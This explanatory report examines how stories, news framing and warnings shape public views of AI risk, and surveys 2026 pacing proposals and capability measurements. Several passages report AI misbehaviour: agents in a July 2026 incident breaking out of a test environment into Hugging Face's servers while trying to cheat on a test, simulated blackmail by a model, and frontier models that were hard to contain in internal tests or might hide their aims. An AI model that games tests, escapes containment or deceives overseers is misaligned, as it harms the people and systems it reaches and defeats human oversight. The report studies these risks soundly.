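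Cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner developed from studies of television, holds that years of exposure slowly shape what people expect of the world. If the theory is right, people who have seen the most films about rogue machines should be the most afraid of AI, and one more film should make hardly any difference. Since researchers can't randomly assign children to grow up with or without science fiction, the best practical test is to survey the same people for years and see whether heavy viewing comes before the fear or after it.

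A single vivid story could change beliefs much faster. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, apply this to news about chatbots and suicide, which may lead readers to think such deaths are more common than they are. This effect should appear at once and fade as people forget the story. Researchers can test for it by showing the story to a random half of a sample, then asking everyone the same questions that day and again weeks later.

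Stories can also supply a *frame*, an account of who is to blame and what should happen next. A reader who hears about an escaped AI agent and thinks of Skynet from the *Terminator* films may want an off switch, while one who thinks of a leaking chemical plant may want better engineering and a fine. Researchers could test this by giving people two versions of a news report that differ only in the comparison. The version that mentions Skynet should mainly affect people who know the films.

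### Science fiction and "killer robots"

In 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published one of the best-known tests of whether science fiction affects opinion on banning autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", an image that the media took up, as Young and Carpenter note in Good Authority, a politics site. They surveyed about 1,000 people and varied whether the questions about science fiction came before those about the weapons.

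People who had seen a lot of science fiction films were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they answered the film questions first. But in the summary that Bleeding Cool quotes, the two researchers say the question order had this effect only among "the most fluent science-fiction buffs", not in the sample overall.

The link between viewing and opposition is a correlation, and viewers choose their own films, so the films may not have caused the opposition. The order of the questions is better evidence because the researchers controlled it. It suggests that reminding keen fans of the films leads them to draw on the films when judging a real policy. But the effect appeared only among those fans, which makes it more likely to be a fluke, and it may not apply to most voters, who are not science fiction fans.

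The phrase "killer robots" seems to have little effect on public support by itself. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that support for the campaign was the same whether the question used its name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, or described it as a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were making use of a fear people already had.

In the British survey by Cave and colleagues, respondents were just as concerned that people would come to prefer AI to one another, a story few of them had heard, as that machines would replace people, a story most had heard. If hearing a story were the main source of fear, the better-known one should have worried them more. This is only a rough check, because the researchers described each story before asking about it and only 42% of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI. Still, people can evidently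 worry about a story they hadn't heard before the survey.

### Wording and warnings

Critics of AI journalism often object to saying that programs "think" and "decide", because they believe such language makes readers overestimate the programs. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 718 people in the United States in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles, either about the models behind chatbots or about recommendation systems such as those of Netflix and Amazon. One version of a sentence said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

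The wording made almost no difference. With the results for both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control, and was inconclusive on the other. The experiment could have missed a very small effect, or one that builds up over years of reading, as cultivation theory predicts.

Another 97 people read openly alarming material: a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and an account of simulations in which an AI model threatened blackmail. Their view of AI's effect on society became more negative. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the results are under one hypothesis than under another. The evidence for this change was overwhelming, with a factor of about 147,000. They also found good evidence,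 with a factor of about 37, that these readers lost confidence in safety testing.

The result on loss of control was inconclusive, even though participants had just read mostly about that subject. A change in the question may explain this. Before reading, participants said whether it might become harder to override AI systems. Afterwards, they said whether humans might be unable to turn such systems off. Fewer people would agree with the second statement regardless of what they had read, so the change could hide a real increase in fear. The questions on safety testing also changed, so the question about society, which was identical both times, is the most reliable of the three. Even for that question, the researchers compared readers' answers only with their own earlier ones.

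What a text says about AI therefore seems to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms. This makes careless use of human verbs for AI less worrying, but a few pages of selected articles can still change some opinions within an hour. The participants answered straight after reading, so their answers don't show how long the change lasts.

### Making a distant risk feel close

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen the effect of a story by putting the reader in it. For *The As-If Machine*, they built an AI program that asks people about their lives and then helps them write about a possible future. In one experiment (1,007 participants), the future was a 14-month wait for a specialist after cuts to medical training grants. In another (894 participants), it was a cyberattack on satellites. For comparison, some participants read an expert's story on the same issue,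 and others used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

Writing about their own lives made people feel closer to the risk than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. A difference of 0.36 means that roughly 64% of the writers felt closer to the risk than the average person who read the story, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

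The effect on policy opinions depended heavily on the subject. Compared with the expert's story, the program raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations and support for science funding by 0.16. Compared with unrelated writing, the gain for science funding was 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance. In that experiment, people who already knew the issue well hardly changed their views on funding.

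Neither subject was AI risk, so applying the results to it takes some guesswork. Losing control of AI probably resembled the satellites more in 2023, when few people had thought about it, than in late 2026, after it had been in the news for months and the parties had begun to differ. If so, stories about it may already have had much of their effect.

A similar pattern appeared at a Harvard University event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees' median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. Among people new to the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. But only 89 people completed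 both surveys, all of them had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. The audience was also unusual, since its median estimate was already 50% before the event.

Changing people's estimates may not get them to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Respondents saw four of the 18 messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, messages about children also did well, and messages about extinction scored lowest. Extinction ranked fourth of six themes even among 18- to 24-year-olds, who were the most receptive to it.

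Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy groups and want the public to demand rules on AI. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious motive to find that such warnings don't work on others. But their method ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked message might persuade some people. They also did the survey nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, when it was easier to dismiss a machine escaping its makers as fiction.

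### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think stories about extinction do damage even if nobody acts on them. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The critics argue that attention is limited, so every hour that newspapers and governments spend on a hypothetical superintelligence is an hour they don't spend on biased hiring software, false arrests after faulty facial recognition, or fake pornography. Many add that this suits AI companies, which would rather discuss a distant catastrophe than the faults of their products. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest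 risk.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each of the causal claims behind the argument that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. For example, some critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then made more people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did cause the hype, the hype would not necessarily take attention away from present harms.

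The best experimental test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated AI's dangers. If the critics are right, people who read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the difference between these two groups.

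| Rating of AI's immediate harms | February 2024 (3,000 Americans) | May 2024 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June 2024 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six differences are in the opposite direction from what the critics claim. Only the +0.18 difference remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it means that reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about present harms. As expected, the headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. People in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

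The −0.42 result deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. After the same adjustment, its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The larger experiment in June did not reproduce it, so chance is the most likely explanation. But half the May sample was British and the June sample was entirely American, so the headlines may affect people differently in Britain.

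In a University of Zurich article, Hoes makes the modest claim that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments provide little evidence about the effects of months of coverage, since participants read five headlines once. The ratings in the table also let participants call two dangers severe without choosing between them, whereas a congressional committee that holds a hearing on one has less time for the other.

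The distraction argument was mainly about institutions like that committee. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. It concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the idea that individuals are distracted, but leaves open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers could study these questions by counting hearings, grants and enforcement cases on present harms before and after a surge of talk about extinction. They would still have to account for whatever else changed over the same period, which was a great deal after ChatGPT.

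Stories and news coverage probably don't change what ordinary people believe, at least in the short run. They might change what legislators believe, but experiments on the public won't settle whether they do.

### The president and the film

The best-known example of fiction reaching a decision-maker is President Joe Biden watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI called the Entity that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that he saw the film one weekend at Camp David, the presidential retreat. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, also watched it and said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about". The article appeared on the morning of 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed an executive order requiring leading AI developers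 to share safety test results with the government.

Reed's remark sounds half like a joke, and it takes for granted that Biden was already concerned. Two days later, Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. It quoted the same sentence from Reed, in which he made no such claim.

The rest of Boak and O'Brien's report describes months of other influences. Biden's science advisers and Cabinet had each discussed AI at two meetings. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software turn three seconds of a voice into an entire fake conversation. Boak and O'Brien connect these fakes to the order's provisions on labelling AI-generated material. Work on the policy had also begun before the film came out in July. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order* describes Reed, already in charge of the administration's AI strategy, hosting outside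 experts at the White House that spring.

The anecdote is good evidence that Biden saw the film and that a close aide thought it gave him more to worry about. It doesn't show that the order would have been later, weaker or different without the film. Evidence of that would be something like a draft that changed after the weekend at Camp David, or a clause that nobody had proposed before. A clause on fake voices would prove little, because Biden could have got the idea from either the film, where the Entity imitates a voice, or a real demonstration he had heard. The anecdote may be famous because the film was the easiest part of a long policy process for reporters and readers to remember, which would be an example of the availability heuristic.

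Other people who work on policy do think films matter. ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, as being "continually struck" by how much the *Terminator* films influence debate about them. Scharre wonders whether people would fear such weapons at all without the films. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter studied the question more systematically by interviewing leading campaigners and attending their events. This method can show how people use stories when they argue about a treaty, but it has the same weakness as the Biden anecdote, because nobody can observe what the campaign would have been like without *The Terminator*.

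### How the press reported July 2026

When OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, journalists immediately compared the news to films. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison published a blog post titled *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, though the post itself is a sober guide to the technical documents. *The Economist* also thought the news sounded like a science fiction film, according to The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026), a press round-up subtitled "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own".

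An Associated Press story, published by ABC7 as *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), went furthest in comparing the incident to films. It opens with the joke that James Cameron, who made *The Terminator*, "did warn us", and it calls 22 July "Skynet Day", although the break-in had happened earlier in the month. It also compares the agents to HAL, to the alien queen who learns to use a lift in *Aliens* and to the velociraptors that open a door in *Jurassic Park*. The story says only under its second subheading that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". AsiaOne ran the same story in Singapore the next day as *For some, so-called Skynet Day came too close to sci-fi* (2026), so one agency's choice of comparison can look like the judgement of many newsrooms.

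The velociraptor comparison is fairly good, since the news was that something had got out of an enclosure its keepers thought secure, but the Skynet comparison is poor because the July agents were only trying to cheat on a test.

Other journalists covered the incident without referring to the films. Booth called it a loss of control and asked what similar behaviour would do inside a hospital or a power grid. Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai, in a TechCrunch article that The Week excerpts, blamed a "very human mistake", a test environment that contained insecure software. *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026), published in Futurism, questioned the company's account, but the summary above the article still used the imagery of a prison-break film, with "a gang of rogue AI models busting out of the lab".

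These articles are a handful of examples, and measuring the coverage fairly would require a large random sample. The polls from that summer also cannot separate the effect of Skynet headlines from the effect of the news itself, since nearly everyone got both together. An experiment could separate them by giving one group the Associated Press version and another the TechCrunch version, then asking each group whether the remedy is an off switch, a safer test environment or a fine. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that the film references would matter less than the choice of whom to blame.

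## What researchers and AI companies have warned about

By the time the Hugging Face break-in made the news in July 2026, researchers and AI executives had been publicly warning about advanced AI for more than three years. Many of the same people wrote or signed these warnings, but the claims and requests in them differ. People can sign a joint statement that a danger is serious without agreeing on what to do about it. A call for a pause proposes a specific action, so people who share the concern may still refuse to sign. An insider's resignation is mainly evidence of what one person concluded after seeing the work up close. A company's proposal usually has the most detail, including what the company itself will do, but the company has a product to sell.

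### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

The pause letter of March 2023 called for the most specific action. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause would apply only to training models larger than GPT-4, which very few developers could attempt, and would not affect other research or existing products. The institute suggested that the limit could be based on the amount of computation in a training run. It cited as its precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) agreed on rules for continuing safely.

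Critics said a pause would let other countries catch up. The institute answered that six months was too short for that, but admitted that the work it wanted done would take longer. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. The leading companies did not agree to a pause.

The extinction statement that followed in May 2023 is one 22-word sentence. It gives no probability, date or policy, which may be why Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei could all sign it and go on building larger models. It compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, without claiming that the three are equally likely to kill everyone. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both honestly sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not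 signed.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The statement had almost 65,000 signatures when the institute published *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The signatories included eight Nobel laureates and people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

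Supporters of the statement described it differently. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that it called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. Both descriptions are defensible, because the statement would forbid the work until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. How long the ban lasted would depend on who counted as a scientist and how many had to agree, and it might never end if a dissenting fifth of researchers could block a consensus.

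None of these documents shows what share of experts agree with it, since people who disagree don't sign.

### Amodei's January 2026 essay

In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay in which he asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked what a competent security official would tell a head of state about it. He said it was not certain that progress would continue at the same rate, but that if it did, AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years.

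Loss of control was only part of what worried him. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes him as most afraid that AI might give an unskilled and disturbed person the biological means to kill millions. He also feared that authoritarian governments would use AI to entrench themselves, and that AI companies were a danger because of their influence over users. The first two are forms of misuse, which would be no less likely if AI systems obeyed their operators perfectly.

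In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei said he aimed to map the risks and begin a "battle plan" to defeat them. By his own account, he came to support slowing AI down only in September of that year.

### The staff statement and Coxon's resignation

Employees of AI companies brought the idea of pacing to the public. At the end of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later had 1,171. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories and credit Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, with coining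 the term "pacing".

The statement warned that AI research done by AI might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It said companies and countries were under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that nobody had the technical or political means to coordinate a slowdown. The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack but did not mention the attack.

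On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under. He did not accuse either company of faking it. He believed researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems. The staff statement had described the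 same competitive pressure, but its signatories kept their jobs and asked the government for help.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to find one.

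Hubinger's 10% estimate is a personal judgement about an event that has never happened, so nobody can check it against past cases, and another expert with the same information could reasonably say 1% or 40%. His remark about the missing plan describes work he is in charge of, so he is in a very good position to know whether it is true.

Amodei (2026) is wary of such probabilities for another reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay that also proposed legislation, he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong.

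### The argument for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build its successors. Amodei warned that, if unchecked, this acceleration could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

His second reason was the July incident, which he did not see as just one company's failure. Similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if the attack had been its own.

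Amodei uses these two premises to forecast that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet. The forecast assumes that the agents would behave no better than they did in July, but developers had strong reasons to improve the agents' behaviour and might succeed. Nobody has measured how much more capable than the July agents such a swarm would have to be. Even after September 2027 it will be hard to say whether he was right, because a swarm could be capable of such an attack without ever carrying it out.

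The argument also depends on extra time being useful, and Amodei's view on this has changed. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing suitable to study. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so working on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models misbehave in complicated ways, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

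This explains why Amodei would want time for laboratory research now but not in 2023. It is a weaker answer to the 2023 letter, which called for the pause mainly so that companies could agree on how to proceed safely and governments could start overseeing the largest models. Neither task required models that could deceive anyone. Amodei now lists time for public deliberation as a benefit of pacing, and the public could have used that time in 2023 too.

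It is also uncertain how much a year of research would achieve. Methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, particularly if those models can distinguish tests from real use. Amodei would presumably reply that this is a reason to start while models are still weak enough to study safely.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. The model is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
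2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to do and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

The first step is meant to let companies trust one another's promises, since a company that slows down while its rivals secretly carry on only hurts itself. The slowdown itself comes with the second step, and Amodei sets a limit on it. He wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China's, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

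Because of that limit, a nine-month lead would let democratic countries delay critical levels of capability by nine months at most, but Amodei hopes for a year or two. Unless the lead is longer, the second step can't provide the time he wants, and his plan depends on the third step, which he expects to be hard.

### Agreement and objections

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of three rival companies endorsed the essay on the day it appeared. Within an hour, Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz writes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, though he had signed the 2023 pause letter. Altman agreed at lunchtime that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the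 details needed working through.

None of those posts said how much slower AI should develop. Altman later said that safety measures such as monitoring were worth their "significant costs". He seems to see the slowdown as a side effect of more careful work, whereas Amodei also wants companies to agree on limits to the rate of progress. A few days before the essay, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements and shared ways of tracking progress towards recursive self-improvement. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that the company would support international rules on when development should slow or stop, according to ABC News. OpenAI has also agreed to admit embedded evaluators.

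Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who is more optimistic about AI's direction, rejected a coordinated slowdown. ABC News reported that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. If they are right, a company can slow down without its competitors' agreement whenever its own tests show that it should. The staff statement, however, says that competition prevents companies from doing this. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed it six weeks earlier.

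David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that a slowdown would let adversaries without the same scruples catch up. He also dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei accepts the first point, so he limits the slowdown to the length of the American lead. The dare is harder for him to meet, because he argues that if only one or two companies slowed down, the others would take the lead.

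### Fears inside the companies

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three wrote to the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. They denied being the source of a leak to the press. This is one side of a dispute, but if they are right about the effect on their former colleagues, the public may hear less from the people who see problems first.

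On 24 November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The July incident supports this, since one of the models in that attack was unreleased. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

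The report doesn't show what most employees think, because "many" could mean fifty people or a thousand. But it describes difficulties with particular models in tests, which is more informative than a general fear about the future. Outsiders would need the test results to judge how serious the difficulties were.

### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI's progress comes from METR, the evaluator that helped investigate the July attack. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had been about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27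 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

At that rate, the time horizon grows about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) had earlier estimated slower growth. The last column of the table shows the yearly growth for each doubling time.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average, as of August 2025 (ryan_greenblatt) | About 210 days | 3.3 times |
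| 2024 (ryan_greenblatt) | About 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 (ryan_greenblatt) | About 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 update (Kinniment and colleagues) | About 3.6 months, or 110 days | 10 times |

A tenfold increase in time horizon does not always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive than it looks, but it doesn't account for the recent growth, because current models are well past 30 minutes.

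The type of task matters more. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but few jobs consist only of such problems. METR also tried tasks that need judgement. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to research next also takes judgement, so this weakness could slow recursive self-improvement.

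METR looked for evidence of such self-improvement inside Anthropic in October 2026. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz's alarmed newsletter summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. These findings support Amodei's first premise. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,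 and outside researchers can't yet check which is right.

None of these figures measures control. A time horizon shows whether a model can finish a task, but a model that can work for 27 hours might follow every instruction or might cheat whenever it gets stuck. METR's doubling time supports the first of the four premises behind the fear of losing control, that AI systems will become very capable, but it isn't evidence that their aims will go wrong or that operators will fail to notice. Faster progress makes both problems more serious if they exist, because an agent that works alone for a day can do more before anyone checks on it, and developers have less time to study each model before training the next.

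### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI is improving but doubt that this will quickly give it much power. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates inventing new AI methods from building useful products and from getting ordinary organisations to adopt those products, which is the slow step. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Hospitals and power companies have even more reason to be slow, since mistakes are dangerous and regulators are watching.

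Narayanan and Kapoor also think people have ways to control AI besides giving it the right aims. An organisation can restrict what a system has access to, monitor it, require a person to approve important actions and install automatic shut-offs, as engineers do with other dangerous machines. They expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of supervision. They doubt anyone would put a system that recklessly pursues a single goal in charge of something important, because it would already have failed at smaller jobs.

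They recommend making society resilient, for example through better cyber defences, instead of drastically restricting AI. They think keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies could make things worse, because everyone would depend on those companies' safeguards.

The July incident supports both sides of this dispute. Bad behaviour showed up in a test and did little harm, and ordinary precautions such as better isolation and closer monitoring would have helped. But the agents reached Hugging Face's servers although nobody had chosen to use them there, so an organisation's caution about adopting AI is little protection against somebody else's agents. Slow adoption is also least likely at AI companies, which were already using AI to write most of their code and where recursive self-improvement would happen. The argument that a dangerous system would fail at small jobs first also doesn't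 account for a system that hid its aims, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, because it would do small jobs well.

Kapoor welcomed METR's new open-ended tasks in November 2026 and was not surprised that models did poorly on them. He thought understanding what AI can do would take much more work. If AI continues to fail at tasks like these, he and Narayanan will look right about the pace of change, though a system doesn't need good judgement about philosophy to break into computers.

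### Longer forecasts

Other critics think the dangers are further away. The writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts of the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time with figures from OpenAI's and Google's own research work. Extrapolations based on METR's measure gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's (Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). If the extrapolation predicted that a model could handle a 33-hour task, OpenAI's figure would be about one hour. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

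Real research has vaguer instructions than a test and relies more on unwritten background knowledge, so we should expect some gap. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that AI will soon do year-long projects unaided. But AI research could still speed up a great deal if a system reliably saved researchers an hour at a time, thousands of times a day.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave longer forecasts in a November 2026 debate, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He thought the full automation of work was equally likely to come before or after 2040.

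Erdil has argued in earlier work that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and that AI experiments take enormous amounts of computing power. A company with a million AIs doing research might therefore find most of them waiting for the same computers. METR had seen no such bottleneck in its work at Anthropic by October 2026, but a shortage of computing power might appear only once AI did much more of the research.

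Erdil's median of 2040 and Amodei's 6 to 12 months are forecasts of different events. Amodei's swarm would need to be very good at breaking into computers and keeping control of them, but it could be very bad at most other jobs. Erdil's 20% is also high for a sceptic, and someone who accepted it might still want embedded evaluators and a way to slow down in place before 2029.

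## Whether to believe a warning from a company that sells AI

In October 2026 Anthropic was asking investors to pay for more of a technology that it thought people might lose control of. It filed a prospectus that month, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public. About 100 of the 335 pages were on risks, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). Earlier that month Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had told bankers and economists in Bangkok that the "singularity", the point at which technology outstrips the abilities of its makers, had already begun.

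The 100 pages are weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. Companies put nearly every risk they can think of into a prospectus because shareholders can sue over one they leave out. Clark's speech and Amodei's essays are harder to explain as legal caution, since no law required them.

### Why a company might warn about its own product

There are at least five possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions about what the company will do next.

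| Explanation | Why the company warns | What it should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Its leaders think the danger is real and that careful developers should be at the front | Accept costs that rivals don't, and hold back a model that looks unsafe |
| Advertising | A product that could endanger the world sounds worth paying for | Talk up the product's power, especially before a launch or share sale, and play down embarrassing faults |
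| Burdening rivals | A large company can afford to comply with strict rules and a small one can't | Back expensive rules with few exemptions for small firms |
| Avoiding harsher rules | Offering mild rules early may prevent strict ones | Make voluntary promises and support a weak national law that overrides state laws |
| Keeping staff | Researchers who fear AI prefer an employer who shares the fear | Announce safety measures when employees complain or leave |

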